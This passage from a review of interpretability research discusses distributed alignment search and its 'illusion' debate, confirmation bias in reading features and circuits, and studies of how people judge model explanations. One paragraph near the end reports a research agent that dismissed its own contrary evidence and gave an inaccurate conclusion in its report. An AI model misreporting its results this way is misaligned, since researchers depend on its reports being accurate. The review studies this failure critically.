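Circuits of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

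Wang and colleagues left all the shared MLP blocks intact and studied only the heads. Their circuit still depends on those blocks, because disabling every MLP block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. Some of the heads are not specific to IOI either. Five of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit for GPT-2 small also belong to the IOI circuit. One of them, a name mover, copies capital letters in the acronym task. "Name mover" is a fair description of what this head does in IOI sentences, but its more general job seems to be copying. Li and Subramani also found that the few heads shared by one model's circuits had general-purpose roles.

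### Groups of features in attribution graphs

Features might be a better unit than heads or neurons. Lindsey and colleagues' diagram tracing "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is an attribution graph. They tested its hand-labelled groups of features by intervening on them. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

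This is strong evidence that the group as a whole carries information about the state. It doesn't test each feature's label, and members of a group can differ a lot, as the heads called value fetchers do. It also doesn't show that the same features matter in other prompts about capitals. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features aren't both consistent and specific either.

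## Interventions that succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use

Lindsey and colleagues chose the "Texas" features by hand before swapping them for "California" ones. Researchers can instead have an algorithm search a model's activations for a swap that produces the predicted answer. They then don't need to guess where the model stores a concept, but the search may find a swap that works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

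### Patching along a direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation. If a concept is a direction in the activations, it makes sense to replace only the part that lies along that direction. The researcher runs the model on a base input and copies this part from a run on a source input. The patched activation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where b and s are the activations in the base and source runs. Each row of R is a direction of length 1, at right angles to the other rows. Rs and Rb measure how far the two activations extend along these directions, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a change to the activation. Everything at right angles to the chosen directions keeps its base value. For a single direction v, the formula becomes b + (v·s − v·b)v.

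Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R from examples of the desired effect. For the indirect-object task, it works like this:

1. The researcher states a hypothesis, such as that GPT-2 small records whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. They collect pairs of sentences and work out what each patch should do. The base might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source might begin "When John and Mary". If the patch copies the position of the repeated name, the model should now avoid the first name in the base sentence, "Mary", and answer "John".
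3. Training adjusts R to make the predicted answer more likely after the patch. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests R on new sentences. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches that give the predicted answer.

DAS can find variables that patching neurons misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. Researchers could not find separate sets of neurons that held the result of comparing each pair. They found both results after rotating the axes of the hidden layer. But DAS trains the rotation R only on the model's final answer, regardless of how the intervention produces that answer.

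### A toy network with a silent pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and computes three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which always equals x, because h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant.

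Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₁ and h₂ separately | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch along the sum of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

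In the last row, v is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The component along v is 0.71 for the base activation and 3.54 for the source activation. The patch multiplies the difference, 2.83, by v, which adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, and the effect on the output comes from h₂. The patch gives exactly the predicted answer by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never has in normal use. Someone who saw only the output could not distinguish patching this direction from patching h₃.

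### An MLP block that seemed to record the order of names

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the repeated name's position to the name movers through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. The MLP block of layer 8 (counting from 0) is between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

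The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in this block's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured what percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. At 100% the two names are tied on average, and above that the wrong name is ahead.

| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
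| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly increased the lead, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half. The block's output weights turn its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions can't affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, which removed the part that the name movers can't read.

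Other checks also pointed to a dormant pathway:

- On ordinary sentences, the disconnected part of the MLP direction distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the remaining part did. It played the role of h₁ in the toy network.
- The block's normal output was only weakly sensitive to the name order. After the patch it depended on the order strongly, and in the opposite direction.
- The researchers repeated the search in an MLP block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

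The random block is the most telling check because it serves as a null model. The causal test was misleading here, and a close look at the mechanism showed this. Looking only at the patched answers would not have revealed the problem. Testing on new sentences would not have revealed it either, because the test sentences already used names, objects, places and templates that were absent from training.

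Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. An MLP block receives any signal carried by the residual stream it reads, so some combination of its hidden activations will vary with that signal. Its output weights can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream. Both conditions in the toy example are therefore likely to hold in every MLP block between two components that communicate.

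The effect was stronger in GPT-2 XL. Patching one learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part or patching the whole block eliminated the effect. Such interventions closely resemble a popular method of editing facts through a small change to an MLP block's output weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

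### What the two sides disagree about

Several of the inventors of DAS objected to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main result, with an accuracy of about 4% for the MLP direction and 70% for the residual stream direction. The two sides therefore agree on the results of patching these directions, but disagree about whether the MLP result is large enough to matter, whether removing the disconnected part is a fair test, and what an explanation should describe.

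Wu and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can remove half of a name's lead by lowering its probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, which changes nothing in practice. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, so patching one of them seldom changes the answer. Their sentences also start far from a tie, with the right name typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of the right name's lead reduces this to roughly 6 times, which is a substantial effect for a block that supposedly plays no part in the task.

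Wu and colleagues use the toy network to object to the test. In this network, a direction is disconnected if it is at right angles to the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the one direction the network really uses.

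This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the output is 5 again. The remainder of the misleading direction points the same way, so it also gives 5. The test can't separate good from bad directions in the toy network because only one direction reaches its single output. In GPT-2 small, where hundreds of dimensions reach the output, the two learned directions gave very different results. Wu and colleagues are still right that a faithful direction may have a disconnected part, since ordinary inputs also cause variation in dimensions that later layers ignore. A large loss of effect therefore suggests that a direction is misleading but doesn't prove it.

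They make a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success on that test shows only that a patch can make the model return the source's answer, and the direction would probably not work for other facts.

The deeper disagreement is about pathways that a patch opens but ordinary inputs do not. Wu and colleagues see these pathways as facts about how the network represents information, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover them. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should identify what the network uses when it does the task. They concede that the toy network can't settle this, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the misleading direction take over the role of h₃ and turns the other two axes into a disconnected unit and a dormant one.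 In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of the residual stream, which they consider unnatural because different components tend to do different jobs.

They also concede that the MLP block might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in every block along the route. The pathway exists, and someone who only wants to control the model could use it. But it seems to be the wrong explanation of how GPT-2 small normally finds the right name, mainly because the search succeeded just as well with random weights.

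### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the axes of an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible function. The function, called an alignment map, converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher patches some of these and converts the result back. The researchers proved that some map fits any algorithm perfectly to any network, under five conditions:

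- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Each layer has activations that lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output.

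Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could discover such maps, using the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm records whether the names follow the pattern "Mary and John … Mary gave" or "Mary and John … John gave". With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly, although these models can't do the task. In a small random network for a pair-matching task, accuracy exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear map, the kind DAS uses, fitted the largest Pythia model almost perfectly only after the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

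The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. One algorithm for matching pairs starts by storing an exact copy of the first object. The trained map fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on 1.28 million. It had enough capacity to memorise a small set but not to learn the complicated function that the proof requires.

Testing with new names showed that the fit in the random language models was false. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the random version of the largest model but still fitted the trained version perfectly. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained version. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial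 role in this kind of analysis.

Geiger and colleagues build their response on the same idea. They compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that a physical system carries out almost any computation under a loose enough definition. They accept that a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But such an implementation may explain very little. A useful explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined.

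Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the sense described earlier. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

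Generalising to new inputs seems necessary but not sufficient to show that an intervention uses the model's normal pathway. Testing for generalisation ruled out the flexible maps on random networks, but the MLP direction in GPT-2 small passed a test with new names and templates. A dormant pathway can work for every sentence of a certain kind even if the model doesn't normally use it for those sentences.

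### Activations that no input produces

The patched activation in the toy network was (3, 2, 1), but every real input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that various common interventions push activations away from their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways and trigger normally dormant behaviour. A related problem in circuit metrics is context distortion, where unusual signals from outside a circuit affect its score.

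Distance from the natural range can't by itself identify a misleading patch. In the toy network, patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, although h₃ is the right unit to patch. Grant and colleagues changed the training objective to keep patched activations closer to natural ones in the dimensions that affect the output. The new objective reduces both harmful and harmless departures. They have tested it only in a few simple settings, and they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

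### Learned directions with more effect than the whole activation

DAS directions often change the output more than patching the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that on CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for whole-state patching. In a study of sentiment, a single direction scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole state. Researchers could easily take such scores to mean that DAS has isolated the concept more cleanly.

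Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, where the sum is exact, patching all three units raises the output by 4. Patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂ raises it by 4, patching h₃ raises it by another 4, and patching along the difference between h₁ and h₂ lowers it by 4.

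A search that rewards large effects will select the parts that push the output hardest the desired way. For the toy network, the best direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it raises the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source run gives only 5. DAS often uses the cross-entropy training objective, which keeps improving as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training can keep increasing the effect long after the answer has changed.

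To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only DAS's training objective. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Across 14 models, DAS trained with cross-entropy far exceeded this effect. On movie reviews, for example, its effect was three times as large in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. When they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. At most of the earlier states they tested, DAS trained with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than copying the whole state, including at some where copying had no significant effect.

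Whole-state patching is a recommended reference for learned directions, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the direction isn't necessarily false, since the rest of the state may contain a real signal that opposes it, as the negative name movers do in the indirect-object circuit. But the size of the effect is then not extra evidence for the direction. Patching Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction has an effect of 46.7%, against −8% for the whole state. For their residual stream direction, the figures are 140.7% and 123.6%, so training probably produced some of that direction's effect too, even though it passed their checks.

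## How confirmation bias enters feature and circuit analysis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 hears "yes" both times and grows more confident. Trying 1-2-3, which breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one, would expose the mistake. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the people whose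 first announcement was wrong.

Testing cases that fit a guess can refute it if the real rule is narrower than the guess, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. For example, if a latent named "bridges" responds only to suspension bridges, a passage about a stone bridge won't activate it, which shows that the name is too broad. But if a latent named "Golden Gate Bridge" responds to landmarks in general, every passage about the bridge will activate it, and only passages about other things can show that the name is too narrow.

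### From choosing a behaviour to publishing a figure

Suppose a researcher believes that GPT-2 small has an attention head that tracks a person's gender and helps the model continue "Mary was tired, so" with "she". That belief can influence each choice the researcher makes in the analysis.

Confirmation bias begins with the choice of behaviour and prompts. If every prompt is about Mary or John, a head that passes on everything about the subject of a sentence can look like one that passes on only gender. Distinguishing the two requires prompts about other subjects, such as a table or a pair of sisters. A name based on one kind of prompt may also not fit ordinary text, where a "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M usually attends more to other tokens. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found that a statistic meant to locate the heads behind a model's social bias mostly reflected which prompt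 the model was reading.

Next the researcher looks for the component by testing all 144 heads for an effect on the choice between "she" and "he". If the test gives a false positive 5% of the time and no head tracks gender, the expected number of false hits is

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is over 99.9%, even when the researcher is unbiased. Bias can enter when the researcher picks the hit whose attention pattern looks most like gender tracking and ignores the rest. An effect as large as that of the name movers is very unlikely to be such a fluke. But a large effect can still mislead, since the search for a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks succeeded just as well with random weights.

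The researcher then reads the passages in which the chosen head is most active. Their apparent theme may depend on the dataset, as it did for a BERT neuron. Many passages from novels may be about couples, while legal documents might suggest a different theme. The researcher can easily count the passages that fit and dismiss the others as noise. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see their own preoccupations in inkblots, and that it can lead to unintentional cherry-picking.

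Once a researcher has named a component the "gender head", a passage about a king or a nurse looks like further confirmation. A name can sound right even when the network has learned nothing, as with the "Stark" latent from an untrained network.

How much should a readable story count? Suppose, purely for illustration, that people can find one for 90 of every 100 real features and for 87 of every 100 meaningless ones. If a candidate has a 50% chance of being real, finding a story raises that to

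(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.87) ≈ 51%

Reaching 90% would take about 65 independent clues of this strength. Someone who considers only the first figure will find the story convincing, because a real feature would usually produce it. The second figure, how often such a story appears without a real feature, has to come from a null model. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks scored similarly to those from trained ones, which is a reason to expect this figure to be high. In the BERT study, the comparable figures for neurons and random directions were almost equal.

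People can also start from a suggested name. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted latents into categories after seeing GPT-4o's proposals. They agreed on 84.2% of the latents, perhaps partly because they had read the same proposals.

To ablate the head, a researcher can replace its output with zero, an average or values from other prompts. They can then measure the effect by accuracy or by the gap between "she" and "he", which gives six possible results. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant by accident, at least one would do so about 26% of the time. Results for the same head are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5% for anyone who can choose which one to report. Psychologists call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". A standard metric can also make a result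 look better than it is, even if nobody picked it for that purpose. For example, tanh SAEs improved on both of Anthropic's usual metrics while their latents became harder to interpret.

Confirmation bias may be least visible in the decision to stop checking. Researchers are likely to look for a bug when a result is disappointing but may simply write it up when it is what they expected. This uneven checking removes errors that count against the hypothesis and keeps those that favour it. The experiments on the coset explanation of permutation networks all came out as predicted, and it was a different team that later tried them on a network where the explanation could not be true.

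Finally, the researcher decides what to publish. A few clean pictures can make a method look better than it is, as the crisp maps from Guided Backpropagation did. Choosing what to validate can mislead in the same way. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of latents and predicted whether each latent would activate on a given passage. Their combined judgement was right for 27 of 30 passages, but the latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is little evidence about the rest. Selection does less harm when readers know about it, as when Lindsey and colleagues disclosed that their cases came from the quarter of prompts on which their method gave satisfying insight.

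### Experiments on people who read explanations

Researchers need experiments to measure how often people accept wrong explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of a classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was right. The explanations came from four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs.

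| Photographs and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants believed 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. They also rated their understanding of the methods lower after learning how they had done.

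Kim and colleagues call participants' belief in wrong predictions confirmation bias, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. No group judged predictions without explanations, so participants may have been inclined to trust any classifier. They also had no hypothesis to confirm. The results do show that the explanations were a poor guide to whether a prediction was right. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that participants didn't see some of the information that the prototype models use, such as how strongly each patch matched.

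When Kim and colleagues told participants what an ImageNet photograph contained, accuracy on the four-way task fell slightly, for example from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet when the classifier was right. They suggest this happened because people who know the right label prefer heatmaps that cover the object. This is plausible, but with 50 participants per study, the drop could easily be due to chance.

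Data scientists know more about models, but they made similar mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and charts showing how much each input contributed. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four participants noticed. Another saw the spike, remarked "Not sure why", and decided that it "makes sense". Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

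Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts explaining a model with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs looked the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were no more likely to voice suspicions or oppose using the model. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

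Much of this may be misunderstanding rather than bias. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score on the charts for single predictions, and only 1.9% could for the other charts. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the correlations between experience and lower confidence were weak. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also found that experts rated explanations of an image classifier 0.65 points lower than beginners did on a five-point scale, though this doesn't necessarily mean the experts' ratings were more accurate.

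People can also give explanations too little weight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each model was ready to sell. One model was normal. Each of the others had either a random top layer, random training labels, unfamiliar breeds to classify, or training photographs in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees.

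Participants usually rejected the models with a random top layer, random labels or unfamiliar breeds, and they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong, seldom because of the maps. The model that had learned backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and it could still name the breeds. These are the average ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
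|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Learned backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty one slightly higher when they saw integrated gradients. For every method, most said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predicted labels because they could recognise the breeds themselves. Relying on the labels was sensible whenever they were wrong, so the study is evidence that people neglect explanations, not that they read them with a bias.

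Asking people whether an explanation helped them does not solve the problem. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used placebo explanations, which mostly restated facts participants already knew, and concluded that user ratings are unreliable without objective measures. Its participants didn't know machine learning or the subject matter, so experts might respond differently.

### Separating bias from other kinds of error

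There is little direct evidence on whether interpretability researchers show confirmation bias. Three researchers with one to three years of experience in the field tested *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing faulty descriptions of latents, by inspecting latents from Gemma 2 9B. The test used case studies instead of a controlled experiment, so it had no comparison that could reveal a bias. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 latents, and their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed on 92.5% of them. But two people with similar training can find the same mistaken interpretation plausible.

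An experiment on confirmation bias would have to give groups of researchers the same latents but different expectations. The BERT study partly met this standard, because its annotators didn't know which sets of sentences were random. In 52% of the random sets, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern. Some of those patterns may have been real but coincidental. At most, the result shows that the annotators readily saw patterns, which is different from favouring their own hypotheses.

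The failures in feature and circuit analysis are therefore mainly evidence of error, and bias is only one possible cause. A weak method can mislead people who have no particular expectations. Leavitt and Morcos argue that because people naturally notice edges, saliency maps that emphasise edges will tend to look right whatever the network has learned. Distributed alignment search found a misleading direction because its training rewards whatever produces the predicted answer. This resembles what a biased person does, but the process is mechanical and involves no beliefs.

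In other cases the data fit more than one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal steps. Two explanations can agree on every output and still describe different algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that researchers who start from different theories may accept the same data and statistics but interpret them differently. Using sparse autoencoders, for example, involves assumptions about how networks represent concepts, even if researchers think of the method as free of theory. Such assumptions can shape what even careful researchers look for.

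One sign of bias would be errors that favour the researcher's hypothesis more often than expected by chance. Published errors do tend to favour it, but journals and readers prefer positive results, so the same pattern would appear even if every researcher were impartial. Some researchers have also clearly resisted their own hopes. Anthropic's team rejected SAEs that had beaten its previous ones on both scores, and Wang and colleagues searched for the worst failures of their own indirect-object circuit and published them. Expectation has probably contributed to some of the mistakes, especially by delaying simple checks such as randomising the weights, but nobody has measured how much.

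### Whether AI systems share the bias

Language models now write many of the descriptions that people once wrote. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models a version of Wason's task with various hidden rules. All of them proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models discovered the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with less bias tended to do better. Reasoning at length improved success without reducing the bias. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the success rate from 33% to 41%, while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

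Confirmation bias here concerns the choice of tests, but many systems that label features don't choose any. Haklay and colleagues describe the common approach, which is to give a language model a fixed set of results and ask for an interpretation in a single pass. The model therefore can't seek out favourable evidence, but the way the examples were selected can still affect its interpretation. Asking what the examples have in common also assumes that they have something in common.

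Agents that run their own experiments are closer to Wason's participants. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, which describes neurons in vision models by finding and generating images that might activate them. The paper lists confirmation bias among the common mistakes that people still need to catch. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis or draws conclusions from very little evidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) criticises earlier agents for stopping at their first finding. Still, judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts 53% of the time on artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, so its bias did not make it worse than people on that task.

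In a more recent case, an agent dismissed evidence after finding it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that made artificial data and announced that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on them. In its report, the agent raised the possibility that the data were unrealistically hard but rejected it for irrelevant reasons, even though an earlier version of its experiment, with easier data, had reached 100%.

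AI systems may also add problems of their own, such as fluent explanations that sound better than they are. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared hypotheses about how a model's play in a strategy game changed during training. Hypotheses from a language model's summaries received the highest ratings, 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.86 for interpretability, while those from individual SAE latents received 0.63 and 0.72. But the summary-based hypotheses did worst when the researchers tested whether a hypothesis helped an observer tell earlier play from later play, with only 21% making a significant difference.

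A language model can also answer from general knowledge or, as with the indirect-object circuit, from memory of published work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) took four cases in which an interpretability tool had apparently discovered the cause of a model's odd behaviour, and asked language models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If a model can guess the cause, the tool may only have supported a hypothesis that was already available.

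A model's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. Researchers with different hunches may correct one another, but a single model describing 300,000 neurons can repeat the same bias throughout. A second model that scores the descriptions may share that bias and therefore give the biased descriptions high scores.

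## Whether to trust the inspection or the metric

In the seven cases so far, neither inspection nor measurement was always right:

| Case | What people concluded from looking | What the test indicated | What later work supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation heatmaps | The map shows what the network relied on | The map stayed the same when every weight was random | Mostly the test. The map is largely a cleaned-up copy of the image, though on some tasks it does change with the network |
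| A BERT neuron's top sentences | The neuron stands for one theme | Other datasets gave other themes, and random directions looked just as meaningful | The test |
| Latents from random networks | A latent such as "papers" is something the network learned | The auto-interpretability score was high too | Neither. The pattern is real, but it comes from the text and not from training |
| SAEs with a tanh penalty | The latents were much harder to read | Reconstruction and sparsity both improved | The inspection of those SAEs, but not the suspicion that the penalty was at fault |
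| Networks that multiply permutations | The neurons multiply matrices, or they sort permutations into cosets | Each team's experiments agreed with its own account | A third account, which fits just over half of the networks |
| Hand-labelled circuits | Each attention head has a role, such as moving names | The indirect-object circuit alone kept 87% of the right name's lead | The outline of that circuit, but not every label in others |
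| A learned direction in GPT-2 small | The MLP block plays little part in the task | Patching the direction removed almost half of the right name's lead | Mostly the first view, since the search worked just as well with random weights |

The last row stretches the word "inspection", because researchers knew from earlier patching, and not from a picture, that the block contributed little.

In most rows the observation was correct. The BERT neuron's top sentences did share a theme, and the patch in GPT-2 small did remove almost half of the lead. The mistake was to infer that the neuron stands for that theme, or that the block normally supplies the name. A new comparison usually exposed the mistake, for example with a random network, a second dataset or a task on which the explanation could not be true. For the random networks and the permutation networks, inspection and the original test agreed,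 so only a new comparison could expose it.

### The case for looking first

Olah and Jermyn argue that a young field should be slow to trust its metrics. They give the example of Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have almost the same averages, spreads and correlation but look very different on a graph. One is a loose line, another is a smooth curve, a third is an almost perfect line with one point out of place, and the fourth is correlated only because of a single stray point.

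A single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but it is unlikely to lead them to one that nobody has considered. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similar stage, because researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept. They criticise papers that define a metric and measure it carefully, with error bars, without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They suspect that such metrics are popular partly because a number fits on a standard graph, a format other scientists consider respectable.

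Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure" in place of statistical significance. This is a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and can't come from the measuring instrument or any other outside source, so it must reflect something in the object itself. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope meet this standard, and would even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first, because chance doesn't produce such a picture. Their example from neural networks is the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier.

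The condition about outside sources matters most. Olah and Jermyn exclude some saliency maps because the structure in them mostly comes from the photograph. The same reasoning excludes the BERT neuron's top sentences and the latents from random networks, whose structure could come from the text. It doesn't exclude the weights of the permutation networks. Later work confirmed that both teams had described the individual neurons in those networks correctly, but each team's account of how the neurons work together failed. Striking structure can therefore show that there is something to explain, but several explanations may fit it. Olah and Jermyn accept this for the curve detectors, whose interpretation they leave open.

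Their rule is easier to apply in hindsight. Many researchers thought Guided Backpropagation's crisp maps contained information about the network until a test with random weights suggested otherwise. Ruling out other sources for a pattern often requires the kind of control experiment that inspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

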